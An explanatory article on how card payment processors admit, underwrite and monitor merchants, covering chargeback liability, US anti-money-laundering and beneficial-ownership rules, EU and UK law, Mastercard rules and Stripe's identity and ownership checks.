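# How card payment processors admit, underwrite, monitor and terminate merchants

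## How card acceptance works and who bears the loss

A business that wants to accept credit or debit cards cannot connect to Visa or Mastercard on its own. It needs a payment processor, a company such as Stripe, PayPal or Adyen that handles card payments for merchants. The processor checks who is applying and what they sell before deciding whether to accept the business. Afterwards it monitors the payments, and it can close the account. Processors do this partly for legal reasons and partly because of how money moves through the card system, above all who has to pay when a sale goes wrong.

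Every Visa or Mastercard payment has four parties: a cardholder, a merchant, an issuer and an acquirer. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The acquirer is the bank or licensed institution that brings the merchant's payments into the network and is responsible to the network for them. The card network links issuers with acquirers and sets rules that bind both. A payment facilitator often works between the merchant and the acquirer. It signs up merchants under its own arrangement with an acquirer and passes their payments to that acquirer. Merchants that join this way are called sponsored merchants.

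### One payment of $100

Suppose a customer pays $100 on a website for a place at a workshop three months away. The organiser is a small business that uses a payment facilitator.

Authorization comes first and takes seconds. The customer enters the card details, and the request passes from the facilitator to the acquirer, then through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks whether anyone has reported the card stolen and whether the customer has enough credit left. It approves or declines, and the answer travels back the same way. No money has moved yet. The issuer has checked only its own customer and knows almost nothing about the workshop. The companies on the merchant's side are responsible for checking the organiser.

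In clearing, the acquirer sends the final details of the sale to the issuer, which posts the $100 to the cardholder's account. In settlement, the network then works out what each bank owes the others, and the issuer pays. In the United States, issuers pay the network over the Federal Reserve's real-time transfer system, according to *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Acquirers usually pay merchants through the Automated Clearing House, which moves payments in batches. Some acquirers pay selected merchants before the issuer's money arrives, which increases the acquirers' potential losses.

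The last step is payout. With a facilitator in the chain, the acquirer pays the facilitator and the facilitator pays the organiser. Mastercard (2026) lets a facilitator use these funds only to pay its sponsored merchants, and treats the debt to the merchant as outstanding until the merchant has the money.

Stripe deducts its fee from the organiser's $100. Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026* lists the standard US price for an online card payment as 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $3.20 here. Most of that goes to the issuer as interchange, a fee that the network sets. Visa's US interchange rate for an ordinary rewards credit card used online is 2.04% plus 10 cents, or $2.14, according to a copy of the rates published by SeamlessChex, a payments vendor. The $100 divides as follows.

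| Party | Share of the $100 | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | $96.80 | The sale, whatever it has already delivered, and a dispute fee |
| Issuer | $2.14 | The cardholder's unpaid bill, and fraud that it cannot charge back |
| Facilitator, acquirer and network together | $1.06 | For the facilitator or acquirer, the whole $100 if the merchant cannot repay it |

The last share depends heavily on the card. The issuer takes $2.70 on Visa's most expensive consumer credit card, which leaves 50 cents, but only 26 cents on a debit card under the federal fee cap, which leaves $2.94.

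### The same payment, three months later

When the workshop doesn't take place, the customer writes to the organiser, gets no reply, and complains to the issuer. This leads to a chargeback, the forced return of a card payment after the cardholder or issuer disputes it. (Visa calls it a dispute.) The OCC sorts chargebacks into four kinds: technical ones, such as an expired authorization; clerical ones, such as double billing; complaints about quality, which include goods that never arrived; and fraud, where the cardholder denies making the purchase. The workshop chargeback falls under complaints about quality.

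When a customer disputes a charge, the issuer gives the customer a temporary credit and asks the merchant for documents. If the issuer upholds the complaint, it sends the charge back through the network to the acquirer, which takes the money from the merchant. The merchant can contest this by sending evidence that the sale was valid. The issuer may then charge the payment back a second time, and the acquirer can appeal to the network for arbitration. A merchant that fails to produce a requested sales record in time loses the dispute, whatever the merits.

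A dispute can arrive long after the merchant has been paid. US federal rules give a credit card customer 60 days from receiving the statement to report a dispute, and the networks may allow longer. The OCC says the acquirer's contingent liability can last up to 180 days. When a merchant sells something for later delivery, customers have no reason to complain until the delivery date, so the merchant may have had the money for months before the first dispute.

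An organiser that is still in business can survive a chargeback, but it is expensive. Checkout Page lists a Stripe fee of $15 for each dispute received and another $15 for responding. If Stripe also keeps its original $3.20 fee, an organiser that received $96.80 must pay $115, which leaves it $18.20 worse off than if it had never made the sale. If it contests the dispute and loses, the loss rises to $33.20.

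If the organiser, who is the merchant, has gone and cannot pay, the facilitator owes the money, and if the facilitator cannot pay, the acquirer owes it. The money is collected in the reverse order. Adyen's *Chargeback and refund coverage* explains that the network automatically recovers the amount from the acquirer, and the customer gets a full refund through the issuer. The acquirer must then recover the money from the facilitator, and the facilitator from the merchant, so the loss falls on whichever of them cannot collect.

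The acquirer cannot contract out of being the last party liable for losses. Mastercard makes it responsible for "all acts and omissions" of its facilitators and their sponsored merchants, and bars any term in a merchant agreement that would limit the acquirer's responsibility. An acquirer may let a facilitator check and monitor merchants on its behalf, but remains responsible if the facilitator does so badly.

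The acquirer can make the facilitator promise to cover losses. In its 2014 handbook, the OCC says of the outside sales organisations that sign merchants for banks that such a promise is only as good as the finances of the company making it. Many of the most serious losses at banks came from merchants that these organisations had brought in, even where the organisations had agreed to bear the losses. Chargebacks from a single fraudulent merchant, or a connected group of them, can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and the OCC warns that they can cause a bank to fail. The rule that creates this danger is still in Mastercard's 2026 text.

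### Why a processor is a kind of lender

The OCC writes that processing card payments is "technically not an extension of credit", but the acquirer still relies on the merchant's creditworthiness. The closest equivalent in ordinary banking is a guarantee. By accepting the workshop organiser, the processor has in effect promised to refund every ticket buyer if the organiser fails to deliver and cannot pay.

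The companies handling the organiser's payments can lose far more than they earn from it. If the organiser sells 200 tickets a month at $100 each, always three months ahead, it holds $60,000 at any time for workshops that have not yet taken place. At $1.06 a ticket, the payment companies together earn $212 a month before their own costs. If the organiser disappears and every waiting customer disputes the charge, the loss equals more than 23 years of that income. A seller of instant downloads with the same turnover would expose them to far less, since its customers already have what they paid for. Instant delivery does not prevent fraud disputes, however, because cardholders will still dispute charges made by someone else.

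Adyen says it cannot get the money back from a merchant that has stopped using Adyen or gone bankrupt. To limit such losses, it may take a deposit or delay settlement. Mastercard expressly allows acquirers to withhold money as a reserve.

Many of the questions a processor asks a new merchant are ones a lender would ask. The OCC's minimum standards for a merchant file include a credit report on the principal of the business, financial statements or credit reports on the business itself, and bank references. The law also requires some of the same questions, mainly to keep out money launderers and people under sanctions.

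The two motives do not always lead to the same checks. Credit checks become more thorough as the sum at risk grows, and the OCC observes that many acquirers were moving towards limited underwriting for low-risk or low-volume merchants. A processor that holds back enough of a merchant's money also has no need to find anyone when a sale goes wrong. So a business with no person behind it, making small sales with immediate delivery, might not worry a processor much on credit grounds alone. If anything stops that business, it will probably be the legal and network requirements or the processor's fear of fraud.

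### Three ways to sell by card

In direct acquiring, the merchant signs a written agreement with the acquirer, which is responsible for checking the merchant. Adyen is itself an acquirer and can work this way. Mastercard may charge an acquirer up to $2,500 a day for each merchant whose payments it submits without such an agreement in force.

A payment facilitator acts as the acquirer's agent in signing merchants, so a small business can start selling without negotiating with a bank. Stripe and PayPal typically take on small merchants this way. Once a sponsored merchant passes $10 million a year in Mastercard volume, it must sign with an acquirer directly, unless its facilitator meets extra conditions on supervision or the merchant belongs to an exempt category such as hospitals or schools.

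A merchant of record is the company that is legally the seller to the cardholder. It sometimes resells another firm's product, in which case that firm needs no merchant account for those sales. Chargebacks fall first on the merchant of record. Stripe also offers this through its Managed Payments service, which *Pricing built for businesses of all sizes* lists at 3.5% on top of the usual fees. That would bring the cost of the $100 sale to about $6.70.

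One company can fill more than one role, as Stripe does. Someone who knows only that a business "uses Stripe" therefore cannot tell who checked it or whether the card network regards it as a merchant.

### What makes a human accountable

An accountable human is a real, identifiable person who has authority over a business, can be reached, and can be made to bear consequences for it. A business can meet some of these four requirements and fail the others.

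The most basic requirement is that there is a real person. Neither a company's registration papers nor a name with a plausible date of birth proves this. The typical failure is a synthetic identity, an invented person assembled from real and false data.

The person must also have enough authority over the business to make commitments for it and to make it stop. Processors look for formal signs of this authority. The OCC's list includes a signed corporate resolution where one applies, and Mastercard can demand a statement about the merchant's location signed by an authorised senior executive or officer. Such a signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because a nominee, a real person who lends their name to a business that someone else controls, may hold the office and sign the form without any say in what the business does.

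The person must also respond when asked. Card disputes routinely test whether a merchant responds, since a merchant that ignores a request for records loses the dispute. But software can write the response. Visa has been piloting a service called Dispute Recovery Manager, which contests chargebacks for merchants with AI-generated responses. A prompt, well-argued reply is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote it or even read the request.

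Finally, the person must have something to lose if the business does harm, such as money, a credit record, or the chance to open another merchant account. A listing on MATCH, Mastercard's shared database of terminated merchants and their principal owners, can jeopardize that chance. Someone with no assets and no plans to trade again may pass the other three tests but fail this one. A reserve protects the processor, but it does not ensure that this person has something to lose, because the money may belong to a company whose real controller stays hidden.

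### The life of a merchant account

Mastercard's standards for screening, monitoring and registering merchants are in Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025). A merchant account usually passes through these steps, though some processors let payments begin before they have finished checking:

1. The business applies, describes what it sells, and names its owners and an account representative, the person who will open and manage the account.
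2. The processor checks that the business and these people are real.
3. It underwrites the business, deciding whether to accept it, on what terms and with what security.
4. If the business is in a high-risk category, the acquirer registers it with the network.
5. Payments and payouts begin.
6. The processor monitors sales, disputes and the merchant's website, and may ask for more documents or change the terms.
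7. The merchant leaves or the processor closes the account, in some cases with a listing on MATCH.

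## Which laws and network rules require the checks

Whether the law requires a processor to carry out these checks depends on what kind of company it is. In the United States, two companies can sell a merchant the same service while only one has a legal duty to find out who owns the merchant. In the EU and the UK, the law applies to almost every company allowed to offer the service. In addition to any legal duties, acquirers in every country must follow card network rules.

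A processor's duties follow from the answers to these questions:

1. Where does it serve merchants, and under what licence? An EU or UK payment institution has its own statutory duties.
2. In the US, is it a bank? If so, the full set of federal rules applies.
3. If it isn't a bank, does it take in money and pass it on? If so, it is a money transmitter unless it meets the conditions of an exemption for payment processors.
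4. Do the states where it works require a licence?
5. Through which acquirer does it reach the card networks, and what has it promised that acquirer?

A processor that doesn't have a duty under the third question often has it under the fifth. Sanctions law applies whatever the answers, so every US company must avoid dealing with people and firms on the Treasury's sanctions lists.

### The Bank Secrecy Act

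The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the main US law against money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes the regulations under it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made anti-money-laundering programs mandatory for financial institutions, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). Under these programs, institutions must monitor their customers and report suspicious transactions. The program requirements may soon change, since FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026) would rewrite them.

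Two regulations under the act cover customer identity. The older one, the customer identification rule, requires a bank to establish the identity of anyone who opens an account. When a merchant accepts cards through a payment facilitator, the facilitator holds the account at the bank. On a plain reading, the rule therefore requires the bank to identify the facilitator but not the merchant.

The customer due diligence rule of 2016 goes behind the company to its owners. Until it took effect in May 2018, US banks had no duty to know who owned the companies they served. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) restates its two tests for a beneficial owner:

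- **Ownership:** each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company.
- **Control:** one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as an executive officer.

Under the ownership test, a business may have to name up to four people, or none. If five founders run the workshop business from the previous section as a company and hold 20% each, none of them reaches 25%, so the business names nobody under this test. Indirect holdings also count. If a holding company owns 60% of the business and one woman owns half of the holding company, her share is 30% and the business must name her. If she owned 40% of the holding company, her share would be 24% and the test would not require the business to name her.

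The control test requires every company to name one human being who runs it, so the five founders must still name someone. A company run entirely by software could truthfully leave the ownership lines blank if its shares were spread thinly enough, but it would have no one to name on the control line.

A company could fill in the ownership form untruthfully. It supplies the names itself, and the individual who hands them over certifies that they are accurate. The bank must then verify the identity of each owner "identified to" it, which establishes that the person on the form exists and is who they claim to be. Unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer, it may take the company's word that this person really runs the company, so a nominee with a genuine passport would pass.

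The rule applies only to corporations, limited liability companies, partnerships and similar entities, so it does not cover an organiser who trades in her own name. It also binds only certain institutions. Mondaq's *FinCEN Grants Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* lists banks, securities broker-dealers, mutual funds and two kinds of futures firm, but not money transmitters.

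### The payment-processor exemption

Federal regulations define a money transmitter, roughly, as anyone who accepts money from one person and passes it to another. A payment facilitator appears to do this when it receives a customer's payment and passes it to the merchant. A money transmitter must register with the Treasury and run an anti-money-laundering program. According to the law firm Venable's *Payments Law Tool Kit*, the program involves appointing a responsible officer, collecting customer information, monitoring and reporting suspicious transactions, training staff and paying for an independent audit.

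Most card processing avoids this through an exemption. FinCEN's *Whether a Company that Offers a Payment Mechanism Based on Payable-Through Drafts* (2013) gives its four conditions:

1. The company helps people buy goods or services or pay bills for them.
2. It works through a clearance and settlement system that links only institutions regulated under the Bank Secrecy Act.
3. It acts under a formal agreement.
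4. That agreement is, at a minimum, with the seller or creditor who receives the money.

In the 2013 ruling, the company's customers kept money, or credit that the company had granted them, in accounts with the company. They spent it with paper drafts at participating merchants, some of which also gave out cash. The company argued that its transfers were an integral part of other transactions. FinCEN found instead that moving the money was the service itself, and told the company to register.

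FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business Regulations to a Company* (2014) shows that the way a processor pays its clients can decide whether it is exempt. The ruling concerns a firm that signed up merchants for other processors and also processed payments itself, mostly for charities and religious organisations. Signing up merchants was not a problem, because the firm never held their money in that role. Its own processing met three of the conditions, but the firm had not explained how it paid its clients. If it paid them outside the regulated clearing systems, it would lose the exemption, even though the money had come in through the card networks and the Automated Clearing House.

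The workshop organiser's facilitator meets all four conditions if it sends her money to her bank account through the Automated Clearing House. If it also lets her keep a balance and pay a caterer from it, that new service probably needs a different legal basis, because funds are supposed to go only to the seller who signed the agreement. PayPal, whose users can send money to one another, holds money-transmitter licences.

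Losing the exemption would add a good deal of compliance work for the facilitator, but the 25% ownership test still wouldn't apply, because the due diligence rule doesn't cover money transmitters either. The requirement for a non-bank American processor to identify a merchant's beneficial owners therefore comes from a source other than that rule.

### Why an exempt processor still checks

The requirement to check merchants comes mostly from the sponsoring bank. The bank must run its own anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious transactions, and it can't do either properly for merchants it knows nothing about. As the acquirer, it also pays when a merchant and its facilitator can't. Banks therefore commonly write merchant checks into the contract, including the ownership questions that the law requires them to ask their own customers. Supervisors take an interest in these arrangements.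 NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a tracker kept by an association of state credit union supervisors, records that the Treasury and federal bank regulators proposed new guidance in September 2026 on how institutions manage the risks of working with third parties.

Unlike a statutory duty, a contractual duty is set by the sponsor bank, which decides how strict the terms are and how closely to watch the facilitator. Facilitators with different sponsors can therefore ask the same merchant quite different questions. A facilitator that breaks its contractual duty risks losing its sponsor, which could end its business.

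Almost every state also licenses money transmitters under its own statute, and a state's definition may differ from the federal one. Many states exempt a company that collects money as the seller's agent, but the conditions vary. A processor that FinCEN does not regulate as a money transmitter may therefore still need a licence in some states, and a licensee normally has to show the state regulator that it has an anti-money-laundering program.

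### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 US due diligence rule still requires banks to ask companies about their owners. It is easily confused with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their owners to the government. The government has largely abandoned that reporting requirement.

The requirement for companies to report their owners to FinCEN began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of businesses. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report their foreign owners, unless another exemption applies. The final rule took effect on 14 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends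 Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), and left in place banks' own duty to collect ownership information, so the exemption does not excuse a merchant from naming its owners to a bank.

The repeal leaves banks without a federal record of who owns a domestic company, so they have less to check a customer's answers against and are less likely to catch a false one.

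FinCEN has also relaxed the banks' duty itself. Under the original rule, a bank had to identify a company's owners every time the company opened another account, even twice in a week. Since 13 February 2026, an order from FinCEN has let institutions limit this to three occasions:

- when the company first opens an account with the institution;
- when the institution learns of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
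- when its own risk-based procedures call for it.

On the third occasion, the bank may reuse the old information if the customer confirms, even verbally, that it is still correct and the bank records the confirmation. Banks may also continue to ask for the information every time.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule permanently, and the FDIC (2026), which insures and supervises banks, welcomed the proposal the same day. Two other parts are more contentious. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would confirm that institutions may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it, and would stop them accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Comments close on 19 January 2027, so the February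 order still applies.

WilmerHale welcomes the permanent relief, arguing that collecting the same information again has little value. That is true unless the information has changed, as it does when a company changes owners after opening its first account. If nobody tells the bank and its procedures don't prompt it to check, it will still have the previous owners on file after the new ones start receiving the money.

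### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, acquiring card payments is a regulated activity. A company that contracts with merchants and passes them their money generally needs a licence or must act as the agent of a company that has one. The Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive treats licensed payment institutions, like banks, as "obliged entities" that must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for a processor that holds merchants' money, but a firm that supplies only the software and never holds the funds can stay outside these rules.

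An exempt American facilitator that fails to identify an owner breaches its contract with its bank, whereas a European one breaks the law, and its supervisor can fine it or withdraw its licence.

At present each EU country applies the directive through its own legislation, and the details vary. From 10 July 2027 Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply directly across the Union. For merchant checks it makes several changes:

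- **The threshold.** The directive treats a holding of more than 25% as a sign of ownership. The regulation counts 25% or more, and lets the European Commission set a lower figure for types of company that carry higher risk.
- **Control.** Processors must look for people who control the company by other means alongside the ownership test, even when that test has already produced a name.
- **No owner found.** If a processor has tried everything and still finds no beneficial owner, it must identify the company's senior managing officials and verify their identities.
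- **Updates.** Processors must refresh customer information at least every year for higher-risk customers and every five years for the rest.

The change in threshold matters because equal partnerships between four people are common. Four founders with exactly 25% each fall below the directive's ownership threshold but will all meet the regulation's, as they already do under the American test.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, based in Frankfurt, will begin directly supervising selected large cross-border institutions in 2028. National supervisors will continue to supervise the others.

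In the UK, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 apply directly to payment institutions, which the Financial Conduct Authority supervises. The ownership test is still more than 25%, so the same four founders would not meet it unless one of them controlled the company by other means. The UK also keeps a public register of people with significant control over companies, and a processor must report any material discrepancy between the register and the merchant's account. American processors have no comparable federal register to check against.

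### What Mastercard requires

Mastercard imposes its duties by contract, so they apply whether or not national law exempts the processor. Its Rule 1.2 requires every issuer and acquirer to keep a written anti-money-laundering program as a condition of its licence. The program must cover customer identification, monitoring and reporting, record-keeping, risk assessment, staff training and independent testing. Mastercard may examine the program at the institution's expense and may suspend the institution's licence if it falls short. Visa has its own rulebook for acquirers.

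The same rule requires acquirers worldwide to screen their merchants against US, EU and UN sanctions lists, both when they join and afterwards. Acquirers must also refuse a company if people under US or EU sanctions together own 50% or more of it. This can catch owners whom the 25% test misses. If three sanctioned people each own 20% of a company, they own 60% together, so the acquirer must refuse it. But none of them would appear on an American ownership form, so a processor that collects only the names the due diligence rule requires would miss them.

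Rule 5.1.1 requires the acquirer to verify, before it signs or renews a merchant, that the merchant is a "bona fide business", obeys the law and can protect card data. The procedure is in section 7.1.1 of Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025). For each new merchant, including one that joins through a facilitator, the acquirer must ensure that someone does the following:

1. Collects information about the business and each principal owner, verifies it, and screens for sanctions.
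2. Confirms that the business operates legally in a country the acquirer's licence covers.
3. Searches MATCH, the database of terminated merchants, including the web address of any online seller.
4. Checks that the merchant's name doesn't belong to another company, to prevent impersonation.
5. Makes sure that the name in payment messages is consistent with the registered one.
6. Sets fraud controls suited to the business, such as limits that trigger a review.
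7. Assigns the merchant category code that best describes what the business does.
8. For a merchant whose charges continue until the customer cancels, identifies any outside firm with access to card data and ensures that it is registered as appropriate.

The first item comes closest to the legal duties, but the section sets no ownership percentage for a "principal owner" and asks for whatever information is "necessary or appropriate", so much depends on the acquirer's own policy. The other items cover what the business sells, where it operates and what it has done before, and software could supply most of that information.

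Mastercard is stricter than FinCEN about changes of ownership. An acquirer must repeat the whole screening if it confirms or suspects that a merchant has new owners, or if the merchant changes country or line of business. The network rule therefore requires some of the checks that the February order dropped, though an acquirer still has to notice the change.

The duties also cover sellers who have no merchant account. A marketplace that takes card payments for other people's goods must collect and verify information about each seller and its principal owners. Mastercard requires the acquirer to include this requirement in the marketplace's contract.

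To enforce the list, Mastercard can audit an acquirer's records, which the acquirer must keep for at least two years after a merchant's agreement ends. An acquirer has 30 days from notice to correct any failings. After that, Mastercard may charge it up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, to a maximum of $500,000 in any 12 months. An acquirer that did nothing would also face chargebacks of fraudulent payments.

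A large acquirer can tolerate fines of half a million dollars a year, and because of the grace period, it may not be fined at all for one badly screened merchant. Losing its licence is the more serious threat. By contrast, each skipped MATCH search can bring a fine of up to $5,000, almost two years of what the payment companies together earn from the workshop organiser, so even a processor with little interest in small merchants has a good reason to automate the search.

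| Duty | Source | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity | Bank Secrecy Act | US banks, money transmitters and other listed institutions, but not exempt processors | FinCEN, bank regulators, and the Internal Revenue Service for money transmitters |
| Identify whoever opens an account | Customer identification rule | US banks | FinCEN and bank regulators |
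| Identify owners of 25% or more and one controller | 2016 customer due diligence rule | US banks, broker-dealers, mutual funds and certain futures firms | FinCEN and the institution's regulator |
| Report owners to the government | Corporate Transparency Act | Foreign companies registered in a US state, for foreign owners only | FinCEN |
| Avoid dealing with sanctioned parties | US sanctions law | All US persons and companies | Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control |
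| Hold a licence and meet its conditions | State money-transmitter laws | Companies that meet each state's definition | State regulators |
| Check merchants on the bank's terms | Sponsorship contract | Facilitators and other contractors | The sponsoring bank |
| Identify merchants and their beneficial owners in the EU | National laws under the directive; Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 from 10 July 2027 | Banks and payment institutions | National supervisors, and the new EU authority for selected institutions from 2028 |
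| Identify merchants and their beneficial owners in the UK | Money Laundering Regulations 2017 | Banks and payment institutions | Financial Conduct Authority |
| Keep anti-money-laundering and sanctions programs | Mastercard Rule 1.2 | Issuers and acquirers | Mastercard, which can suspend the licence |
| Verify that the merchant is a bona fide business | Mastercard Rule 5.1.1 | Acquirers | Mastercard |
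| Carry out the screening list | Mastercard Security Rules, section 7.1.1 | Acquirers, and facilitators through them | Mastercard, with fines of up to $100,000 per 30 days |

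## Identifying the representative, owners and controllers

A business applying for a merchant account provides information about itself and the people behind it. Some of the fields about people accept only a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. Stripe's *Standard accounts guide* lists the account representative, the owners and the controller, an executive who runs the company. Some countries also require information about directors. In a small business, one person often fills every role.

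### What the form asks about the business

The applicant first states the type of business, which determines the people it must name. A sole trader names only herself. Stripe treats a company as privately owned unless the applicant specifies another structure, according to its *Identity verification for connected accounts*. Private companies must name their owners, but companies listed on a stock exchange need not.

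The tax number links the business to a tax authority's records. In the US, a business that uploads a tax document must show the exact name it registered with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Stripe's *Acceptable verification documents by country* allows an IRS letter confirming the company's number but not a copy of its application for one. A sole trader or single-member company may use the owner's Social Security number instead. The number then identifies the owner, and Stripe checks the details against that person and ignores the trading name.

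Stripe also looks the business up in official registers where it can. In Singapore it compares the company's legal structure with the national business register (ACRA), and verification cannot proceed while the two differ. In Brazil it checks the name, address and number against the federal company register and checks that the registration is still active, so a dissolved company fails even if all its details are correct.

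The form also has fields for a web address, a product description, a support phone number and a merchant category code, none of which has to identify a person. Stripe's *Required verification information* lists all four under the account itself.

Under its general terms, Stripe (2025) requires the business to be the named holder of the account that receives its money, and the account must be in a country Stripe approves. If Stripe asks for proof, the document must show the holder's name and the account number. The bank that opened the account should already have identified its customer, so Stripe benefits somewhat from the bank's checks.

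### The representative and the contract

Every company needs a representative, even if it is exempt from naming its owners. Stripe's general terms define the representative as "an individual submitting User's application for a Stripe Account", where "User" means the business. In Europe, Stripe collects this person's name, date of birth, address, nationality and contact details, then tries to match these details with existing records. If the match fails, the representative can correct the details, upload documents or take a selfie alongside an identity document. Citizens of some countries can also give a national identity number.

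Anyone who accepts the terms for a business declares that they have "full authority to legally bind User". If the business is a company, their acceptance makes the company a party to the contract but does not ordinarily make them personally liable for its debts. If the workshop organiser in the earlier example trades through a company and disappears owing $60,000 in refunds, Stripe's claim under the contract is against the company. If she is a sole trader, she is both the business and its representative, and the terms bind her in both roles.

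Under its service terms, Stripe (2026) may obtain the representative's credit history and may require a guarantee, which can be a personal one. Anyone who signs a personal guarantee risks their own money if the company fails. But Stripe only reserves the right to ask for one, so having a Stripe account doesn't show that anyone at the company has signed one.

The terms also allow teenagers to open an account from age 13. An account holder under 18, or under the local age of majority, must add an adult representative, who may be a parent. That adult agrees to be "responsible and liable" for what the teenager does with the account. PayPal's US user agreement requires individual account holders to be at least 18 or the age of majority in their state.

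These terms have applied to new Stripe users since 18 November 2025. In its notice of the update, Stripe (2025) gave 1 March 2026 as the start date for most existing users.

Stripe may rely on any instruction given within the account, so the representative does not have to carry out every later action in person. The business must make sure that only its authorised representatives use the account, and it is responsible if an employee or a piece of software with the login details issues refunds or changes settings. By identifying the representative, Stripe learns whom to contact about the account but not who is operating it on a given day.

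### Proof of authority

In many countries, the declaration in the terms is the main evidence that the representative may act for the company. Singapore requires more evidence. Stripe checks whether the public register there lists the representative as an owner, director, chief executive, partner or trustee. The representative must also pass a live check, using either the national digital identity system or a selfie with an identity document.

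If none of the registered officers can manage the account, one of them can sign a letter of authorisation naming somebody else. The procedure is as follows:

1. A registered key officer signs a letter that names the new representative. It must be less than 12 months old, with all names in English.
2. The business uploads the letter and a copy of the officer's identity document.
3. The new representative completes the identity, address and live checks.

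The letter lets a finance manager run the account without becoming a director. Stripe therefore runs the live check on the manager and knows the officer mainly from documents. A careful reviewer would compare the officer's name with the register and, if anything looked odd, reach the officer using contact details the applicant did not supply.

In India, a representative can prove their authority with a board resolution signed by a director, a power of attorney or a letter of authorisation, with separate letters for companies and for registered and unregistered partnerships. In Brazil, Stripe first looks for the representative's name among the authorised people in the company register. If the name isn't there, the representative can declare their own authority, and Stripe records the date and IP address of the declaration. This is much weaker evidence than a Singapore letter, because the representative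 is vouching for themselves.

A representative's authority can also lapse. Stripe warns in its guidance on representatives that verification will fail if the person on the account no longer holds the position. The service terms require a business to report promptly any change in its representatives, owners or principals, but a business that has fallen out with its former manager may not do so.

### Three ownership examples

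In the United States, most private companies must give Stripe the name, date of birth and address of everyone who owns 25% or more of the company and of one person with significant control over it. For US persons, they must also give a Social Security number. Stripe's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements* describes this as a law that all payment processors must enforce, but many processors ask applicants the same questions only because a contract requires it.

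Ana owns all of the workshop company, is its only director and opens the account herself. She is the representative, the owner and the controller, so Stripe has one person to verify. If she asks her office manager, Tom, to open the account, he becomes the representative, but the application must still list Ana as owner and controller. Tom has no shares, so his name on the application does not identify who receives the profits.

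**A company held through another company.** Suppose a holding company owns 50% of the workshop company, Ben owns 30% and Carla owns 20%. Ana owns 60% of the holding company and Carla owns the other 40%. Stripe's *Beneficial ownership by a trust, holding company or other legal entity* explains that a person's indirect stake is the product of the percentages along the chain. If someone holds shares by more than one route, their total stake is the sum of the stakes from each route.

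| Person | Direct share | Share through the holding company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 60% × 50% = 30% | 30% |
| Ben | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Carla | 20% | 40% × 50% = 20% | 40% |

All three are beneficial owners. Carla has the largest total share of the company, but each of her holdings is below 25%, so a reviewer who looked at them separately would miss her.

Multiplying ownership percentages can understate a person's control. Someone with 51% of a holding company that owns 40% of a business has an indirect share of only 20.4%, but she can probably decide how the holding company votes its whole 40%. Stripe therefore also asks who sits on the holding company's governing board or has significant management control over it.

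After the company raises money from investors, Ana holds 24%, Ben and Carla hold 20% each, and three investors hold 12% each. No owner reaches the 25% threshold in the US test, so the company has to name only its controller. That could be Ana if she is the chief executive, but it could also be a salaried manager with no shares.

The requirements vary by country. In most of Europe, Stripe has the company confirm that it has no qualifying owners and then asks for its directors. Stripe's *Beneficial Ownership Verification for Holding Companies* describes a stricter fallback, which lowers the threshold to 10% if nobody holds more than 25%. Where this applies, all six shareholders must complete verification.

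Charities generally have no shareholders to identify as owners. In the US, they name only an individual who can exercise significant control, according to Stripe's *Beneficial ownership requirements for nonprofit organizations*. In Singapore, Stripe must identify and verify all of a charity's directors and key executives.

### Stripe's 2026 changes in Europe and the UK

During 2026 Stripe tightened its checks in 33 European countries, including the UK and Switzerland. Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* (2026) distinguishes identity checks, which verify whether a person exists and is who they claim to be, from relationship checks, which verify whether that person owns or directs the company that named them.

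Stripe now checks these relationships:

| Type of business | Whose link to the business Stripe checks |
|---|---|
| Private company or partnership outside the UK | Owners of more than 25%, or directors if there are none |
| Private company or partnership in the UK | Both owners and directors |
| Non-profit | Directors |
| Sole trader | Nobody, since the person and the business are the same |
| Government body or listed company | Nobody, once Stripe has accepted the exemption |

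If a company has one owner and three directors who are not the owner, Stripe needs to confirm one person's link to the company if the company is in Germany, and four people's links if it is in the UK.

Stripe collects each person's name, date of birth, address and email, plus a job title for directors. It first compares the person's name and the company's details with an outside data provider's records. If that check fails, the company can upload an official document or a signed statement of who its owners or directors are. The signer must already have a documented connection with the company but can be the account representative, so with a signed statement Stripe may be relying on the company's own word.

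The outside lookup is more valuable because it can expose a false answer that a US bank might accept. If the provider or a document shows an owner whom the company left off the form, Stripe reports that owners are missing and keeps the requirement open. The lookup depends on the quality of the underlying records. Stripe's *Company beneficial ownership and director requirement* describes checking owners against national registers and lists the US among countries with ownership requirements, but the US has no such register for domestic companies.

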